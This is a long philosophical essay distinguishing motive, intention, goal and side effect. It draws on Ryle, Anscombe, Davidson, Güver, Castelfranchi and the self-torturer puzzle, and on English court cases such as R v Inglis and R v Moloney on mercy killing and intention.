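Bentham assumed that motives are causes, but Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that stating someone's motive does not name a cause. We can explain why a pane of glass broke by saying that a stone hit it, which is an event, or that it was brittle, which is a disposition. Ryle thought that "he boasted from vanity" resembles the second explanation. It means that the man boasted when he met a stranger and that he does this sort of thing whenever he sees a chance to win admiration and envy, not that a twinge of vanity made him boast.

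Ryle's main argument was that if a motive were a private feeling that caused an action, nobody could know another person's motives, yet people often do. He imagined a man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job during a war. The man may have acted from patriotism or to avoid military service. To find out, we would consider whether he is generally timid and dislikes regimentation, or whether he cares little about money and would give up anything to win the war. We would not ask what pangs he felt when he decided. Ryle pointed out that sentimental people feel many patriotic pangs without doing anything for their country. He also thought that an impartial observer often judges a person's prevailing motives better than the person does.

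One problem with this theory is that a person can act from vanity once without being vain, and people also act out of character. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, adds that a person counts as generous only if generosity has moved her often enough, so we must be able to identify the motive on one occasion before crediting her with the trait. Saying that John joined a tennis club because he is very ambitious implies that ambition tends to move him, whereas saying that his motive in joining was ambition implies only that he joined in order to get ahead. Character is therefore a good clue to someone's motive, but that does not make the motive a character trait.

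Davidson thought that Ryle's analysis depended on the desires and beliefs it was supposed to replace. Even if the man boasts from vanity only once, he must want admiration and believe that boasting will get it. Davidson called such a desire and belief together a primary reason, and he held that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

Alvarez accepts that anyone who acts from a motive has an aim and a belief of this kind, but she does not identify the motive with them. She suggests that a motive is a familiar pattern into which we fit a person's aims, beliefs and actions. Someone who acts from revenge, for instance, aims to harm a person because of a harm that person has done. Suppose a woman gives a relative a lethal overdose, and her reason is that he has a painful chronic illness. Her motive is compassion if she wants to end his pain, and greed if she wants to stop the cost of his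 care from using up her inheritance. If motives are patterns, they cannot be the first link in a causal chain, but the desires and beliefs that make up the pattern still could be.

Anscombe also denied that motives are causes, though she agreed that people can often say what caused them to do something. In one of her examples, a woman shrieks because she sees a face at the window. She knows what made her shriek without studying her own behaviour, and Anscombe called a cause known in this way a mental cause. But, as Güver points out, it would be wrong to say the woman shrieked from the motive of fear. Someone who deliberately leaves a place because she thinks it is dangerous does act from that motive.

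Anscombe recognised three kinds of motive:

- Forward-looking motives are further intentions, such as getting the money.
- Backward-looking motives refer to something that has already happened, as in "I killed him because he killed my brother".
- Interpretative motives, such as friendship, show an action in a certain light without naming a particular past event or future result.

Nora's aim of inheriting is a forward-looking motive. Mara's worry is best understood as an interpretative motive, and so is Owen's sense of duty, unless he is repaying his brother for a past kindness, in which case his motive is backward-looking.

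Backward-looking motives seem the most likely of the three to be causes, because the event they refer to comes before the intention. Anscombe thought they differ from mental causes because they involve ideas of good and harm. The killing of my brother gives me a motive for revenge only if I regard it as a harm and mean to do harm in return. A mental cause, such as a face at the window, can make a woman shriek before she has formed any opinion of it. Anscombe admitted that the distinction between a mental cause and a reason is not always sharp, as when someone says, "I put it down because he told me to."

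These arguments show that a motive, unlike a mere cause, has to make sense of an action, but they leave open whether a motive can also be a cause. Suppose a man kills a creditor who once injured him. If he killed only to escape the debt, revenge was not his motive, even though it would also make sense of the killing. As with Larry's trip to the barber, Davidson can say that the desire to escape the debt caused the action and the desire for revenge did not. A philosopher who denies that motives involve causes needs another way to explain why one of these explanations is true and the other false.

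Mara's worry raises a different problem for Ryle. He distinguished motives from what he called agitations, such as being anxious or startled, and thought an agitation was never a motive. A woman who wrings her hands in anguish, for example, has no purpose in doing so. Ryle thought agitations arise when an inclination meets an obstacle, as one sort of grief is affection that death has blocked. He would presumably say that Mara goes out of affection, and that her worry only shows how strong the affection is. But people do say that someone paid a visit "out of worry", and they mean more by it than when they say that worry made her fidget with her ticket. It seems better to allow that the same feeling can be a motive for one thing a person does and a mere cause of another.

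### A desire behind both senses

Güver proposes that both senses of "motive" refer to a desire. A desire can lead a person to act, as a feeling does, and it also has an object, which gives the action its purpose. The mother who killed out of compassion wanted to end her son's suffering, so "compassion" indicates her desire by naming an emotion. "To steal" indicates the intruder's desire by naming its object. Güver thinks we can often translate one kind of description into the other. If the intruder wanted to steal in order to amass possessions, her motive was greed, but if she believed the goods were rightfully hers, she may have considered her motive righteousness.

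Most people want several things at once, so Güver has to say which desire is the motive. A woman in an ice cream queue wants to find her wallet, pay and eat, and she may also want a happy life. Güver rejects the popular view that her motive is whatever she wants for its own sake, because people want very few things in this way. An athlete's motive for training may be to win an Olympic medal, even though she wants the medal partly to make her parents proud. But a happy life is too remote to guide what the woman in the queue is doing.

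Güver concludes that a person's motive is her "focal" desire, the outermost desire guiding her. Satisfying it completes what she is doing. The woman's motive is therefore to eat ice cream. If she cannot find her wallet and starts to panic, she keeps rummaging in the same bag, but her motive is now to find the wallet.

This definition is difficult to apply to Nora. Her visit ends on Saturday evening, but she may have to wait years for the money. If leaving her brother's house completes her action, then her focal desire was only to keep him company, and the definition leaves her greed out of the explanation. Güver could reply that the visit is part of a longer process that ends when she inherits. But he also says that a person's psychology determines where such a process ends, so this reply risks being circular, using her motive to determine where the action ends and then using that end to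 identify her motive. In a footnote he suggests another test, by which a conscious motive is the furthest desire on which the person took herself to be acting. That test gives the right answer for Nora, but without relying on what completes the action.

The case of Mara and Owen raises a more serious difficulty. Each wants a brother to have company, and each visit succeeds once he has had it. They appear to have the same focal desire, and so the same motive, even though Mara visits out of worry and Owen out of duty. Güver could say that Owen's focal desire is really to do what a brother should. He could similarly say that Mara wants to stop worrying, but that seems false, since she would not be content with a pill that calmed her but did nothing about her brother being alone. Her worry helps explain why she wants him to have company, and we lose that explanation if we replace the worry with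 the desire.

Grief leads to a similar objection. Güver agrees that a person who sobs over a death is not normally acting from a motive, because sobbing merely expresses what she feels. But he thinks that someone who burns the clothes of a person who has just died may be acting from the motive of grief. It is hard to say what she hopes to achieve by this. Perhaps she just wants to burn them, but that is a strange desire, and we need to mention her grief to explain it. Güver's translation works best for motives like greed, where we can tell what the person wants from the name of the trait.

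### Which motives come before the intention

Several of these motives can be inputs to an intention. Mara was worried on Tuesday, before she decided anything, and her worry helped bring about her decision. Her thought of her brother having company could do the same. A past injury also comes before the intention to avenge it, although it influences that intention only through how the avenger interprets it. Owen's belief that a brother ought to visit can come first too. If Davidson is right that people form intentions by judging in favour of an action, this kind of motive fits the chain well.

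Nora's goal, the inheritance, is not an input to her intention in the same way, because what existed before the intention was her desire for the inheritance. She may have been greedy for years before her brother fell ill, and her greed explains why the prospect of his money moved her when it might have left Mara indifferent. But such a trait is a background condition, like the dryness of wood that catches fire, and it would be misleading to call it a step toward this particular intention.

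A motive can still affect what a person does after she has formed an intention. Güver points out that the intention does not replace the desire behind it, which continues to guide her choice of means. Suppose each brother sends a message to the train. If Nora learns that her brother has left everything to a cats' home, she may well get off at the next station. The same news from Mara's brother would make no difference to her, but she might turn back if she heard that friends had arrived to look after him. Before the messages arrive, the two women have the same intention and are doing the same thing, so an observer who wants to know their motives has to ask what would make each of them give up the trip.

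### Several motives, or none

The philosopher Sidgwick thought that people usually act from mixed motives. Mara might be worried about her brother and also want to see an old friend who lives near him. She would then have one intention, to make the trip, and two motives for it. Either motive might have been enough on its own, or she might have stayed at home without one of them. She may not know which is true, because she has never had to choose between the two motives.

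Güver argues that a person can act on only a limited number of conscious motives at once, since she has to find means to each aim and keep track of her progress. This is plausible when the aims require different steps. But if Nora also wants to annoy a cousin who hopes to inherit, she can pursue both aims by being kind to her brother, and the second hardly complicates her plan.

A person can also have a motive without an intention. In an example from Cook (1916), the wife of a rich, disabled man has a motive to kill him but never intends to. Güver explains that she may want to kill him without having settled on doing it. A detective who says that she had a motive might mean only that she stood to gain from his death.

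Whether someone can have an intention without a motive is less clear. Güver mentions doodling during a lecture, which people do intentionally but not normally for a reason. This example does not quite settle the question, because the doodler may have no intention. Philosophers disagree about whether people intend everything they do intentionally.

A better example is a plan for the future. Anscombe considers a person who says what she is going to do and, when asked why, replies, "I just want to, that's all." If someone says this about blinking at three o'clock tomorrow, she has settled on doing it and has no further aim. Such cases should not be surprising because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a person may do one thing for the sake of another, and that for the sake of a third, but the series has to stop at something she does for its own sake.

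On Salmond's account, the woman who plans to blink has no motive because she has no ulterior intent, but on Güver's account she has one because she wants to blink. So a person can have an intention without a motive, if a motive means a further aim. It is much harder to find a case where someone intends to do something but has no feeling, belief or desire that counts in favour of it. Even Cook's other example, a psychopath who intends to kill and has no motive, would be such a case only if he had no desire to kill.

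## Philosophical argument about goals, side effects and vagueness

The woman who plans to blink at three o'clock has the goal of blinking, and she seems to acquire it when she forms the intention. This suggests a different order from the motive-to-goal chain, in which a motive makes a person care about some outcome, the outcome becomes her goal, and she then commits herself to pursuing it. Mara's case follows the chain, since her goal came before her intention.

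### Which comes first, the goal or the intention

The cognitive scientist Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, argues that goals come first. He borrows his notion of a goal from control theory, the study of systems that correct their own errors, such as thermostats. A goal in this sense is a representation of how things should be. A person compares it with how things are and, if the two differ, looks for an action to remove the difference. Someone hammering a nail into a wall may picture the nail fully driven in and keep hammering until it matches that picture.

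On this definition, people have many goals that they never pursue. Someone who wants a sunny day can only hope for one. Other goals require doing nothing, as when Mara leaves the radio off because she wants her brother to sleep. Castelfranchi also thinks desires are only one kind of goal, since a person can adopt a goal from a rule or from somebody else's demand. We can then simply say that Owen has made a duty his goal, without adding that he wants to go in some broad sense.

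An intention, for Castelfranchi, is a goal that has passed certain tests. *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007), which he wrote with Paglieri, describes how a person's beliefs carry a goal from mere desire to intention. In the 2022 version, the main conditions are these:

- Something has made the goal active, such as the news that a brother is ill.
- The person believes that the goal is possible, that nobody has achieved it yet, and that it will not come about without her.
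- She has chosen it over other goals that conflict with it.
- It is consistent with her other intentions.
- She believes that she knows how to achieve it, or can find out, and that she will at least be able to try.
- She has committed herself to it, so that it takes priority over new goals.
- She has reserved time or money for it, and has made a plan or decided to make one.

Mara's goal passes all of these tests on Wednesday. It would have failed the second if she had believed that friends were already keeping her brother company, and it would have remained a hope if she had believed that the hospital was turning visitors away.

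The resulting intention has two layers: an aim and the actions planned to achieve it. In Castelfranchi's example, a person aims to be in Naples tomorrow and plans to buy a ticket, go to the station and take the train. Castelfranchi points out in *Intentions in the Light of Goals* that such an intention can fail in two ways. Mara's train may break down, so she never makes the visit. Or she may arrive and do what she planned, but sit in the next room all day while her brother sleeps and so give him no company.

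Some of the tests seem too strict. Suppose Mara has forgotten that she promised to sing at a wedding on the same Saturday. It is natural to say that she has two intentions and that they clash, which is why she is in trouble when she looks at her diary. If an intention had to be consistent with her other intentions to exist, she could have only one. Bratman's approach is better here, because he treats consistency as a demand that a person's intentions can fail to meet. The test that an intended action must be chosen over a rival goal also seems too strict, because Mara locks her front door on purpose without making such a choice.

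The psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer drew a similar boundary in their Rubicon model (1987), named after the river that Caesar crossed with his army, after which he could not turn back. As Seebaß, Schmitz and Gollwitzer explain in *Introduction*, a person first considers how desirable and how feasible an outcome is. If she thinks it is neither, she will be only weakly committed to it. She crosses the Rubicon when she forms the intention, and then she has to consider when, where and how to act. On Tuesday Mara was still wondering whether to go, but by Thursday she had formed the intention and was comparing trains.

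Whether this model supports the view that the goal comes first depends on what "goal" means. Seebaß and colleagues note that psychologists have used "intention" and "goal" interchangeably since the 1970s, for a resolution to reach an outcome or behave in some way. In that vocabulary, Mara had only a wish on Tuesday and acquired the goal and the intention together on Wednesday. Castelfranchi would say that she already had the goal on Tuesday. This disagreement is mostly about words, since on both accounts the outcome attracts her before she commits to it.

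Some goals do come from intentions, though. *Intentionality*, a set of lecture slides, breaks down the intention to go to Bordeaux into buying a ticket and taking the metro, a train and a tram. Taking the tram then requires finding the stop and buying another ticket. A traveller would not normally have these goals before deciding to go to Bordeaux. Similarly, if Mara picks one of two equally convenient trains, catching it becomes her goal only after she picks it. So the chain from motive to intention to goal is roughly right for means, but ends usually come before the intention.

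Mazzone suggests instead that an intention has parts, including a representation of an end, the value the person places on that end, and her understanding of how the means will lead to it. If so, Mara's goal is part of her intention rather than an input to it or an output of it. This describes her well on Thursday. But if she gave up the trip, she might still want her brother to have company and ring his neighbour instead. The same goal can therefore exist before the intention, as part of it, and after it has gone.

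### Telling goals from side effects

Intentions also have results that are not goals. Mara's trip makes her miss rehearsal and gives her time to finish a novel. According to Seebaß and colleagues, philosophers from the medieval thinker Abelard onwards developed the idea of "oblique" willing for results like these. Bentham applied it to Sir Walter Tyrrel. Suppose Tyrrel was aiming at a stag and did not want to kill the king, but saw that he was as likely to hit one as the other, and shot anyway. Bentham called the king's death obliquely intentional because Tyrrel foresaw it but was not motivated by the prospect of it.

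Bentham's phrase can mislead, because it suggests that Tyrrel intended the death in some roundabout way. All it means is that he foresaw the death as a likely side effect. (English courts have their own rule for results that a defendant foresaw as virtually certain.)

The hired man in Anscombe's example, who goes on pumping after he learns about the poison, is in a similar position. A conspirator might do the same job with the same information, but pump because he wants the household dead. Both men move their arms in the same way, and the same people die. The conspirator poisons the water supply as a means to the deaths, whereas the hired man fills the cistern as a means to his wages, and the poisoning is a side effect. Anscombe thought it was nonsense that he could make the poisoning a side effect by telling himself, as he pumped, that he meant only to earn his living, so something else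 must distinguish the two men.

The legal philosopher Duff identified a difference between intended effects and side effects in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*. An action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not occur, but the absence of a side effect has no bearing on whether the action succeeded. If a filter in the pipes removes the poison, the conspirator's plan has failed, but the hired man has still filled the cistern and earned his money, and is perhaps lucky that the poison was removed.

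The two men would also behave differently if the household started drinking bottled water. The conspirator would have a problem to solve, and he might try poisoning the wine. The hired man would do nothing about it. Likewise, Mara has arranged her Saturday to reach her brother, but she has done nothing to make sure she misses rehearsal. If the choirmaster cancelled it, she would not think her trip had gone wrong.

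These tests apply to means as well as ends. If Mara's train broke down and a stranger drove her the rest of the way, she would reach her brother, but part of her plan would have failed, which is why Duff's test includes partial failure. The tests also distinguish a welcome side effect from a goal. Mara may look forward to finishing her novel on the train, but finishing it is a side effect if she would take the same train anyway. If she chooses the slow train to reach the last chapter, finishing the book is one of her goals.

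Bentham's own criterion, whether the prospect of a result helped to cause the action, may count too many results as goals. Castelfranchi considers a person who avoids doing something unfair. She expects to feel guilty if she does it, and avoiding that feeling may strengthen her habit of behaving well. But normally her aim is to be fair, not to feel comfortable. Duff's test leads to the same conclusion, because if she kept a promise and felt guilty anyway, she would not conclude that she had failed to keep it. So the prospect of a reward can influence behaviour even when the reward is not the person's goal.

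Both tests are harder to use when one result can hardly occur without another. The conspirator might say that he only wanted the household out of the way, and would have been just as happy if the poison had put them to sleep for twenty years. If so, his plan would not have failed if they had survived, and their deaths look like a side effect. But if he chose a lethal dose and checked that it was strong enough, his conduct suggests that he intended to kill them. A man who only had to press a button would have nothing to adjust, so we could not use the tests to refute the same excuse from him.

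### Gaps, conditions and alternatives

Mara might have decided much less than she did. People would describe many of the resulting intentions as vague, but these intentions can leave matters open in quite different ways.

The simplest case is a plan with gaps. Bratman argued that plans are normally partial, and that people fill in the details as the time for action approaches. This is useful because on Wednesday Mara may not know which trains will be running, so a detailed plan would probably need changing. A partial plan still guides her. If she has decided only to "do something for him", she has to work out what would help and keep some time or money free for it.

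A goal can be unspecific without being vague. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman describe someone who intends to buy milk on his way home and will pass seven shops that sell it. His goal is unspecific because he has not settled on a shop, but it is not vague, because everyone could agree on exactly which walks home would count as success. He can walk past any of the first six shops without making a mistake, but if he reaches the seventh without milk, he has to buy it there or give up his intention.

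Other plans are conditional. Mara might intend to visit on Saturday if her brother's friends cannot. Whether she will visit is still open, but she has decided what to do in either case, so she can stop deliberating and ring the friends. A conditional plan lets her prepare for a change in circumstances without changing her mind. Castelfranchi counts intentions that await a missing condition, such as enough money, among those a person has "in agenda". His example is a man who decides in February to spend Easter in Capri.

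Every plan depends on some conditions. Mara would not travel if the station were on fire, but this does not make her intention conditional in any interesting sense, since she has not considered the possibility and does not need to check. At the other extreme, she might say, "I'll visit him if I feel like it on the day." If feeling like it just means deciding to go, she has not yet decided whether to visit.

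The case of someone who pursues two ways of reaching the same goal is less clear. Suppose Mara reserves a seat on the train and also asks a colleague who may be driving that way for a lift. She will use whichever works out, and she knows she cannot use both. She is being sensible, but if she intends to go by train and also intends to go by car, she seems to break Bratman's rule of consistency, as the player with the two linked video games did.

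The philosopher Richard Holton says that Mara partially intends each. He thinks a person can intend to do something while regarding both success and failure as live possibilities, according to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On his view, Mara's intention to take the train is partial because it is one of several she has for the same end. It need not be half-hearted, since she may be completely determined to see her brother, and that may be why she has made two arrangements.

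Goldstein goes further in *A Preface Paradox for Intention* and argues that intentions come in degrees, which should obey the laws of probability. The degree of an intention is how fully a person has the dispositions that normally go with intending. This could help with long lists of plans. Someone might intend each of twenty errands to degree 0.95. If the errands were independent, she should intend to do all twenty only to degree 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 0.36. She could then be firmly set on each errand without being firmly set on completing the list.

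In *Degrees of Intention*, McGinn describes the opposite intuition, that nobody can partially make up her mind. It is odd to say "I somewhat intend to go to the gym", and he thinks this is more than a polite way of saying that one probably won't. We can describe Mara's case in a way that fits that intuition. She fully intends to reserve a seat, to ask her colleague, and to travel by whichever route is open on Saturday. These intentions are consistent with one another and seem to explain everything she does. Holton's notion would be more useful if we could find a case where no such combination of full and conditional intentions fitted the facts.

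### The self-torturer

Some goals are vague in a stricter sense, because no sharp line separates success from failure. Tenenbaum and Raffman call them vague projects and give the example of writing a book. It is vague how good the book has to be and how long it may take. The writer must spend many hours working, but no particular hour is necessary. One Sunday she puts down the newspaper to work, although she would have finished the book even if she had read one more article. But if she had read another article every time she preferred to, she would never have finished it.

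They use this structure to explain a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. In their version, a woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. It has a dial with settings from 0 to 1,000. At 0 she feels nothing, and at 1,000 she is in unbearable pain. Each time she turns the dial up by one setting, she receives $100,000, but she can never turn it down. The device will stay on her wrist for a very long time. Adjacent settings feel the same to her.

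She seems to have good reason to take the first step, since she gains $100,000 and notices no difference. The same argument applies to every later step, but if she takes them all, she ends up with $100 million and in agony, and would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. So she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. No scale of value can represent these preferences, because it would have to place setting 1,000 both above and below setting 0. The standard theory of rational choice therefore implies that she is irrational. But most people like money and would refuse to be tortured for any amount of it, so her preferences look normal.

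A defender of the standard theory can reply that if the pain at setting 1,000 is bad enough to outweigh $100 million, the average step must do more harm than $100,000 can make up for. At least one step therefore isn't worth the money, whether or not she can feel the difference. Arntzenius and McCarthy suggested that she might detect such a difference by trying the settings many times in different orders and describing the pain each time. If she called one setting "moderately painful" on 3.7 percent of trials and the next on 4 percent, that would be evidence that the second hurts slightly more.

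Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, not how often she would use a word. They also compare her to a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of cancer and gives the same pleasure. If one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next, so the standard theory seems to permit only smoking always or never, even though it seems perfectly rational to smoke a few and then stop.

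Bratman's solution was for the woman to decide in advance which setting to stop at. Suppose she plans to stop at 25, with $2.5 million. When she gets there she would prefer to go on, but she can ask what would happen if she did. If she abandons this plan, she has little reason to expect to keep to another, so she would probably go all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person need not expect this. If she stops at 26 instead, she has another $100,000 and feels no worse, so it is hard to see what she did wrong.

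Their own solution is that she has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live relatively free of pain. Each constrains her series of choices as a whole, but neither requires her to stop at any particular setting. She is permitted to stop even when she would prefer one more step. If she never uses this permission, she fails in the second project, and if she refuses every offer, she fails in the first. Stopping at 25 or 26 is rational if both settings are acceptable, while going to 1,000 is not. Her conduct as a whole can therefore be irrational even though no single turn of the dial was a mistake.

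This also explains why the series matters. In another of their examples, Barry has mild back pain, and a trustworthy scientist offers him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Barry should accept, even if his pain is the same as the woman's at a setting where she should have stopped. He does not face a long series of similar offers, so his hope of a life without much pain gives him no reason to refuse this one.

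Critics doubt that vagueness explains so much. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that interests of this kind are graded rather than vague, and that it would be strange to aim at a vague level of sufficiency when writing a book. A writer presumably wants her book to be as good as possible, given everything else she wants to do. That describes what she wants well, but it describes what she intends less well. If she is settled on writing a book, she will at some point have written it, even if it could have been better, and there may be no exact moment at which she finished.

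Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares vague projects to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. If vague projects are only instances of this paradox, they give us no special reason to change the theory of rational choice, and Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman have not shown that the self-torturer's problem differs from it. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each step satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping would, but denies that she ought always to take it. White (2017) considers the advance plan and the vague project both incomplete solutions.

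The dispute is about when the woman should stop. Whatever the answer, she can intend, before touching the dial, to stop in good time without having a particular setting in mind. She would clearly succeed if she stopped at 25 and clearly fail if she reached 1,000, but at some settings in between it may be unclear whether she has succeeded. The intention still guides her, because it gives her a reason to watch how far she has turned the dial.

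### How vague a goal can be

Suppose that, instead of settling on Saturday, Mara says she will visit her brother "some time". One visit would clearly count as success, but she has no deadline. Any weekend would do, just as any shop that sells milk would do, but she does not know which weekend will be her last chance. She can therefore put the visit off every week, without ever reaching a point where she has to go or give up the idea, until it is too late.

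Whether she intends to visit depends on what she has settled. If she has decided to go and is asking only when, she has an intention that leaves the date open, and she will look for a free weekend and hesitate to accept a job abroad. But if she reconsiders the whole matter each Friday and decides against it each time, she has a wish, even if she sincerely says "I'm going to visit him some time". The same words fit both states, which may be why Malle and Knobe's students seldom chose "intend" or "plan" for a woman who dreamed of moving to Europe "some day".

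Owen's resolution to "be a better brother" is vague in more ways. No single act would complete it, and it may always be unclear how much better he has to be. The lecture slides on intentionality distinguish achieving something, such as becoming rich, from maintaining something, such as staying alive. Owen's goal combines the two, since he has to improve and then maintain the improvement. On Castelfranchi's account, he also needs to have more or less specific actions in mind, or at least to have decided to work them out.

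Owen can meet that condition without a precise standard. He might call more often, stop correcting his brother's grammar, and regret it when he notices that he has let a month go by without calling. No particular call is necessary, just as no particular hour was necessary for the book. His resolution also limits his other plans, since he could not sensibly also plan to ignore his brother for a year. If he does nothing of this kind, never wonders what a better brother would do, and would accept any future as consistent with his resolution, it is hard to see what he has settled on.

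So there is probably no minimum level of detail that a goal must have for a person to intend it. The person needs some idea of what would clearly count as failing, and a readiness to look for means and to rule out plans that get in the way. People with specific goals tend to do better than people told only to do their best, so a vague goal may be a poor guide to action, but a person can still intend it. The conditions for intending a goal are themselves vague, and nobody will be able to say whether some resolutions are weak intentions or strong wishes.

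### Vague motives

A person's goal can be precise even if their motive is vague, and vice versa.

Mixed motives are not necessarily vague either. Mara's worry and her wish to see her old friend may both be clear. In that case, anyone who insists on knowing her one real motive is wrong to assume she has only one, and has not shown that either is vague.

In other cases there is a definite answer, but the person does not know it. Someone who is anxious in company may always leave parties early and explain that she has to get up in the morning. Castelfranchi suggests that people like her have learned to expect relief from leaving, and that this expectation can move them without being a goal. They may not understand why they leave, and the reasons they give afterwards may be wrong. He rejects the idea that she has secretly calculated that leaving is best for her. If he is right, we can find out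 what moved her without finding a hidden intention.

There may also be no fact that settles which motive moved a person. Suppose that without the friend, Mara would still have made the trip if the week had gone well but would have stayed at home if it had gone badly, and that the same is true without her worry. We might then know everything she felt and everything she would have done, and still be unable to say whether she went mainly for her brother or for her friend.

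Philosophers will disagree about this case because they disagree about what motives are. On Davidson's theory, there should be a fact about which desires caused her to go, even if nobody can discover it. There may still be no fact about which cause was the main one. On Ryle's theory, her tendencies may not settle the question. If motives are patterns, as Alvarez suggests, two patterns may fit equally well. It is therefore easier to accept that motives can be indeterminate if one denies that they are causes.

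Mara can still know what she intends, since she can say which train she is taking and whom she is going to see. The uncertainty matters when her circumstances change. If she hears on the way that friends have arrived to look after her brother, she may not know whether she still has a reason to go.

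## How courts and ordinary speakers tell intention from motive

Mara may be unable to say whether she is travelling mainly for her brother or for her friend. If her trip were a crime, an English court could usually convict her without finding out, because judges treat intention as part of guilt and motive as a matter for sentencing. Court judgments show how people separate the two when a great deal depends on it, and surveys show that ordinary speakers do not always separate them as judges do.

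### A killing out of compassion

In July 2007, 21-year-old Thomas Inglis fell out of the back of an ambulance and suffered severe head injuries. Doctors saved his life and expected a reasonable recovery, although he would probably never work. According to Newton's *At your mercy*, Thomas's mother, Frances, became obsessed with the idea that he would be a vegetable and that the doctors should have let him die. That September she injected him with heroin. His heart stopped, and the hospital revived him, but he was left far more disabled. In November 2008, while on bail, she gave him a fatal dose and superglued the lock of his room to keep the staff out until he was dead.

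*R v Frances Inglis* (obiterj, 2010) reports that a jury convicted Inglis of murder by ten votes to two. Her lawyers had relied on provocation, which at that time reduced murder to manslaughter if the killer had lost her self-control. The trial judge did not let the jury consider this defence. The Court of Appeal agreed with him, because Inglis had acted with "scrupulous and meticulous care".

The appeal judges also held that her compassion gave her no defence. She injected the heroin in order to kill her son, so she intended to kill him, and an intentional killing is murder whether the killer acts from malice or love. Güver points out that, on this reasoning, the verdict would have been the same if she had merely wanted to get rid of her least favourite child.

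Her motive did affect her sentence. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence in England, but the judge sets a minimum term. Under the sentencing statute, a belief that the killing was an act of mercy is a reason to shorten that term, while planning, the victim's disability and abuse of trust are reasons to lengthen it. The appeal judges decided not to count these three reasons against someone who sincerely believed she was acting out of mercy, and they reduced the minimum term from nine years to five.

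### Whether motive should count towards guilt

The court applied a rule that Güver calls the Irrelevance Thesis. One argument for it is that the victim needs the same protection whatever the killer feels. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes the appeal court as saying that a severely disabled person's life is "not one jot less precious" than anyone else's. If compassion were a defence, a disabled man's protection would depend partly on how other people felt about his life. Frances Inglis's compassion also rested on a mistake, at least at first, because the doctors did not share her view of her son's prospects.

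Another argument is that people could abuse such a defence. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, considered this in a 2006 report that the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Nicklinson v MOJ* (2012) quotes at length. Some would say that compassion is vague and that a killer could use it to hide selfish reasons, especially because people often have mixed motives. A relative who was exhausted by caring for someone and also stood to inherit could truthfully say she had felt compassion.

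The Commission also described the opposite view. Anger could reduce murder to manslaughter under the old defence of provocation, and someone who kills out of fear may be able to plead self-defence, so it is hard to see why compassion should excuse less than anger does. A defender of the present rule can reply that those defences never depended on the feeling alone. Provocation, for example, required a loss of self-control, and Frances Inglis had planned carefully. But this reply gives more weight to the angry killer's loss of control than to the mother's reason for acting, and many people would think her reason should count for more.

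The Commission also gave practical reasons for a partial defence, which obiterj summarises. Every murderer released from prison remains on licence for life, which a genuine mercy killer does not need. If the parties disagree about the killer's motive, it may be better to have a jury decide it than a judge at sentencing. Lawyers also sometimes present a rational mercy killing as diminished responsibility, because the defendant's mental condition, unlike her compassion, can reduce the offence to manslaughter. However, the Commission made no recommendation, because it had not had time to consult the public properly.

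Motive can also matter before a trial begins. In 2010 the Director of Public Prosecutions published a policy on assisted suicide, which is a different offence from murder. Under the policy, one factor against prosecuting a suspect is that compassion was their only motive. So officials think they can identify compassion well enough to act on it, although they use it to decide whether to prosecute, not whether a crime took place.

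Güver's own objection to the Irrelevance Thesis is that its supporters cannot separate motive from intention as sharply as they need to. They say that an intention describes what somebody did and a motive explains why. But "I avenged my brother" gives a motive and also describes what the speaker did, while "in order to restore our family's honour" gives an intention and also explains why he acted. Güver concludes that if intention is relevant to guilt, motive must be relevant too.

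This argument is stronger against the rule when "motive" means an aim, because courts already take some aims into account. In England, someone who enters a building as a trespasser commits burglary if she means to steal, but not if she only wants to shelter from the rain. The rule is much closer to the truth when "motive" means a feeling, since a trespasser who means to steal is equally guilty whether she acts from greed or righteous indignation. Still, courts need not consider every aim just because they consider some. Legislators can decide that an aim to steal matters and an aim to end suffering does not, but they would need a moral argument for that choice and could not rely on the difference between "what" and "why".

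### The plane to Manchester

The clearest judicial statement of the distinction comes from *R v Moloney* (1985), a decision of the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Alistair Moloney, a soldier, stayed up drinking with his stepfather. They had a loving relationship, but they began to argue about who was faster with a shotgun, and Moloney fetched two guns. Moloney loaded first and told his stepfather that he had lost. His stepfather replied that he did not think Moloney had the guts to pull the trigger. Moloney fired from about six feet away and killed him. He told the police that he had not aimed the gun, and he said at his trial that it was "just a lark".

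The trial judge told the jury that a man intends a result if he foresees that it will probably happen, whether he wants it or not. The jury convicted Moloney of murder, but the House of Lords replaced the verdict with manslaughter. Lord Bridge, who gave the main speech, thought the deciding question was whether Moloney had realised, as he pulled the trigger, that the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head. If he had, the conclusion that he intended to kill was unavoidable, even though he loved his stepfather and had no rational motive. If this never occurred to him, he was reckless but did not intend to kill or seriously injure anyone.

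Bridge added that judges often have to explain to juries that intention is different from motive or desire. He imagined a man at London airport who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. Manchester is the last place he wants to be, and his motive is simply to escape pursuit. Bridge thought the man clearly intends to travel to Manchester, because it is morally certain that he will arrive there. The possibility that engine trouble might force the plane to land at Luton does not affect his intention.

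The example shows that somebody can intend a journey without finding the destination attractive. But it is less clear that the man intends to arrive in Manchester, in the sense of having it as a goal. If the plane lands at Luton and nobody is waiting for him there, he has still escaped. By Duff's test, arriving in Manchester looks like a side effect, as Mara's missed rehearsal was. Bridge was therefore using "intend" more broadly than a philosopher who counts only ends and means.

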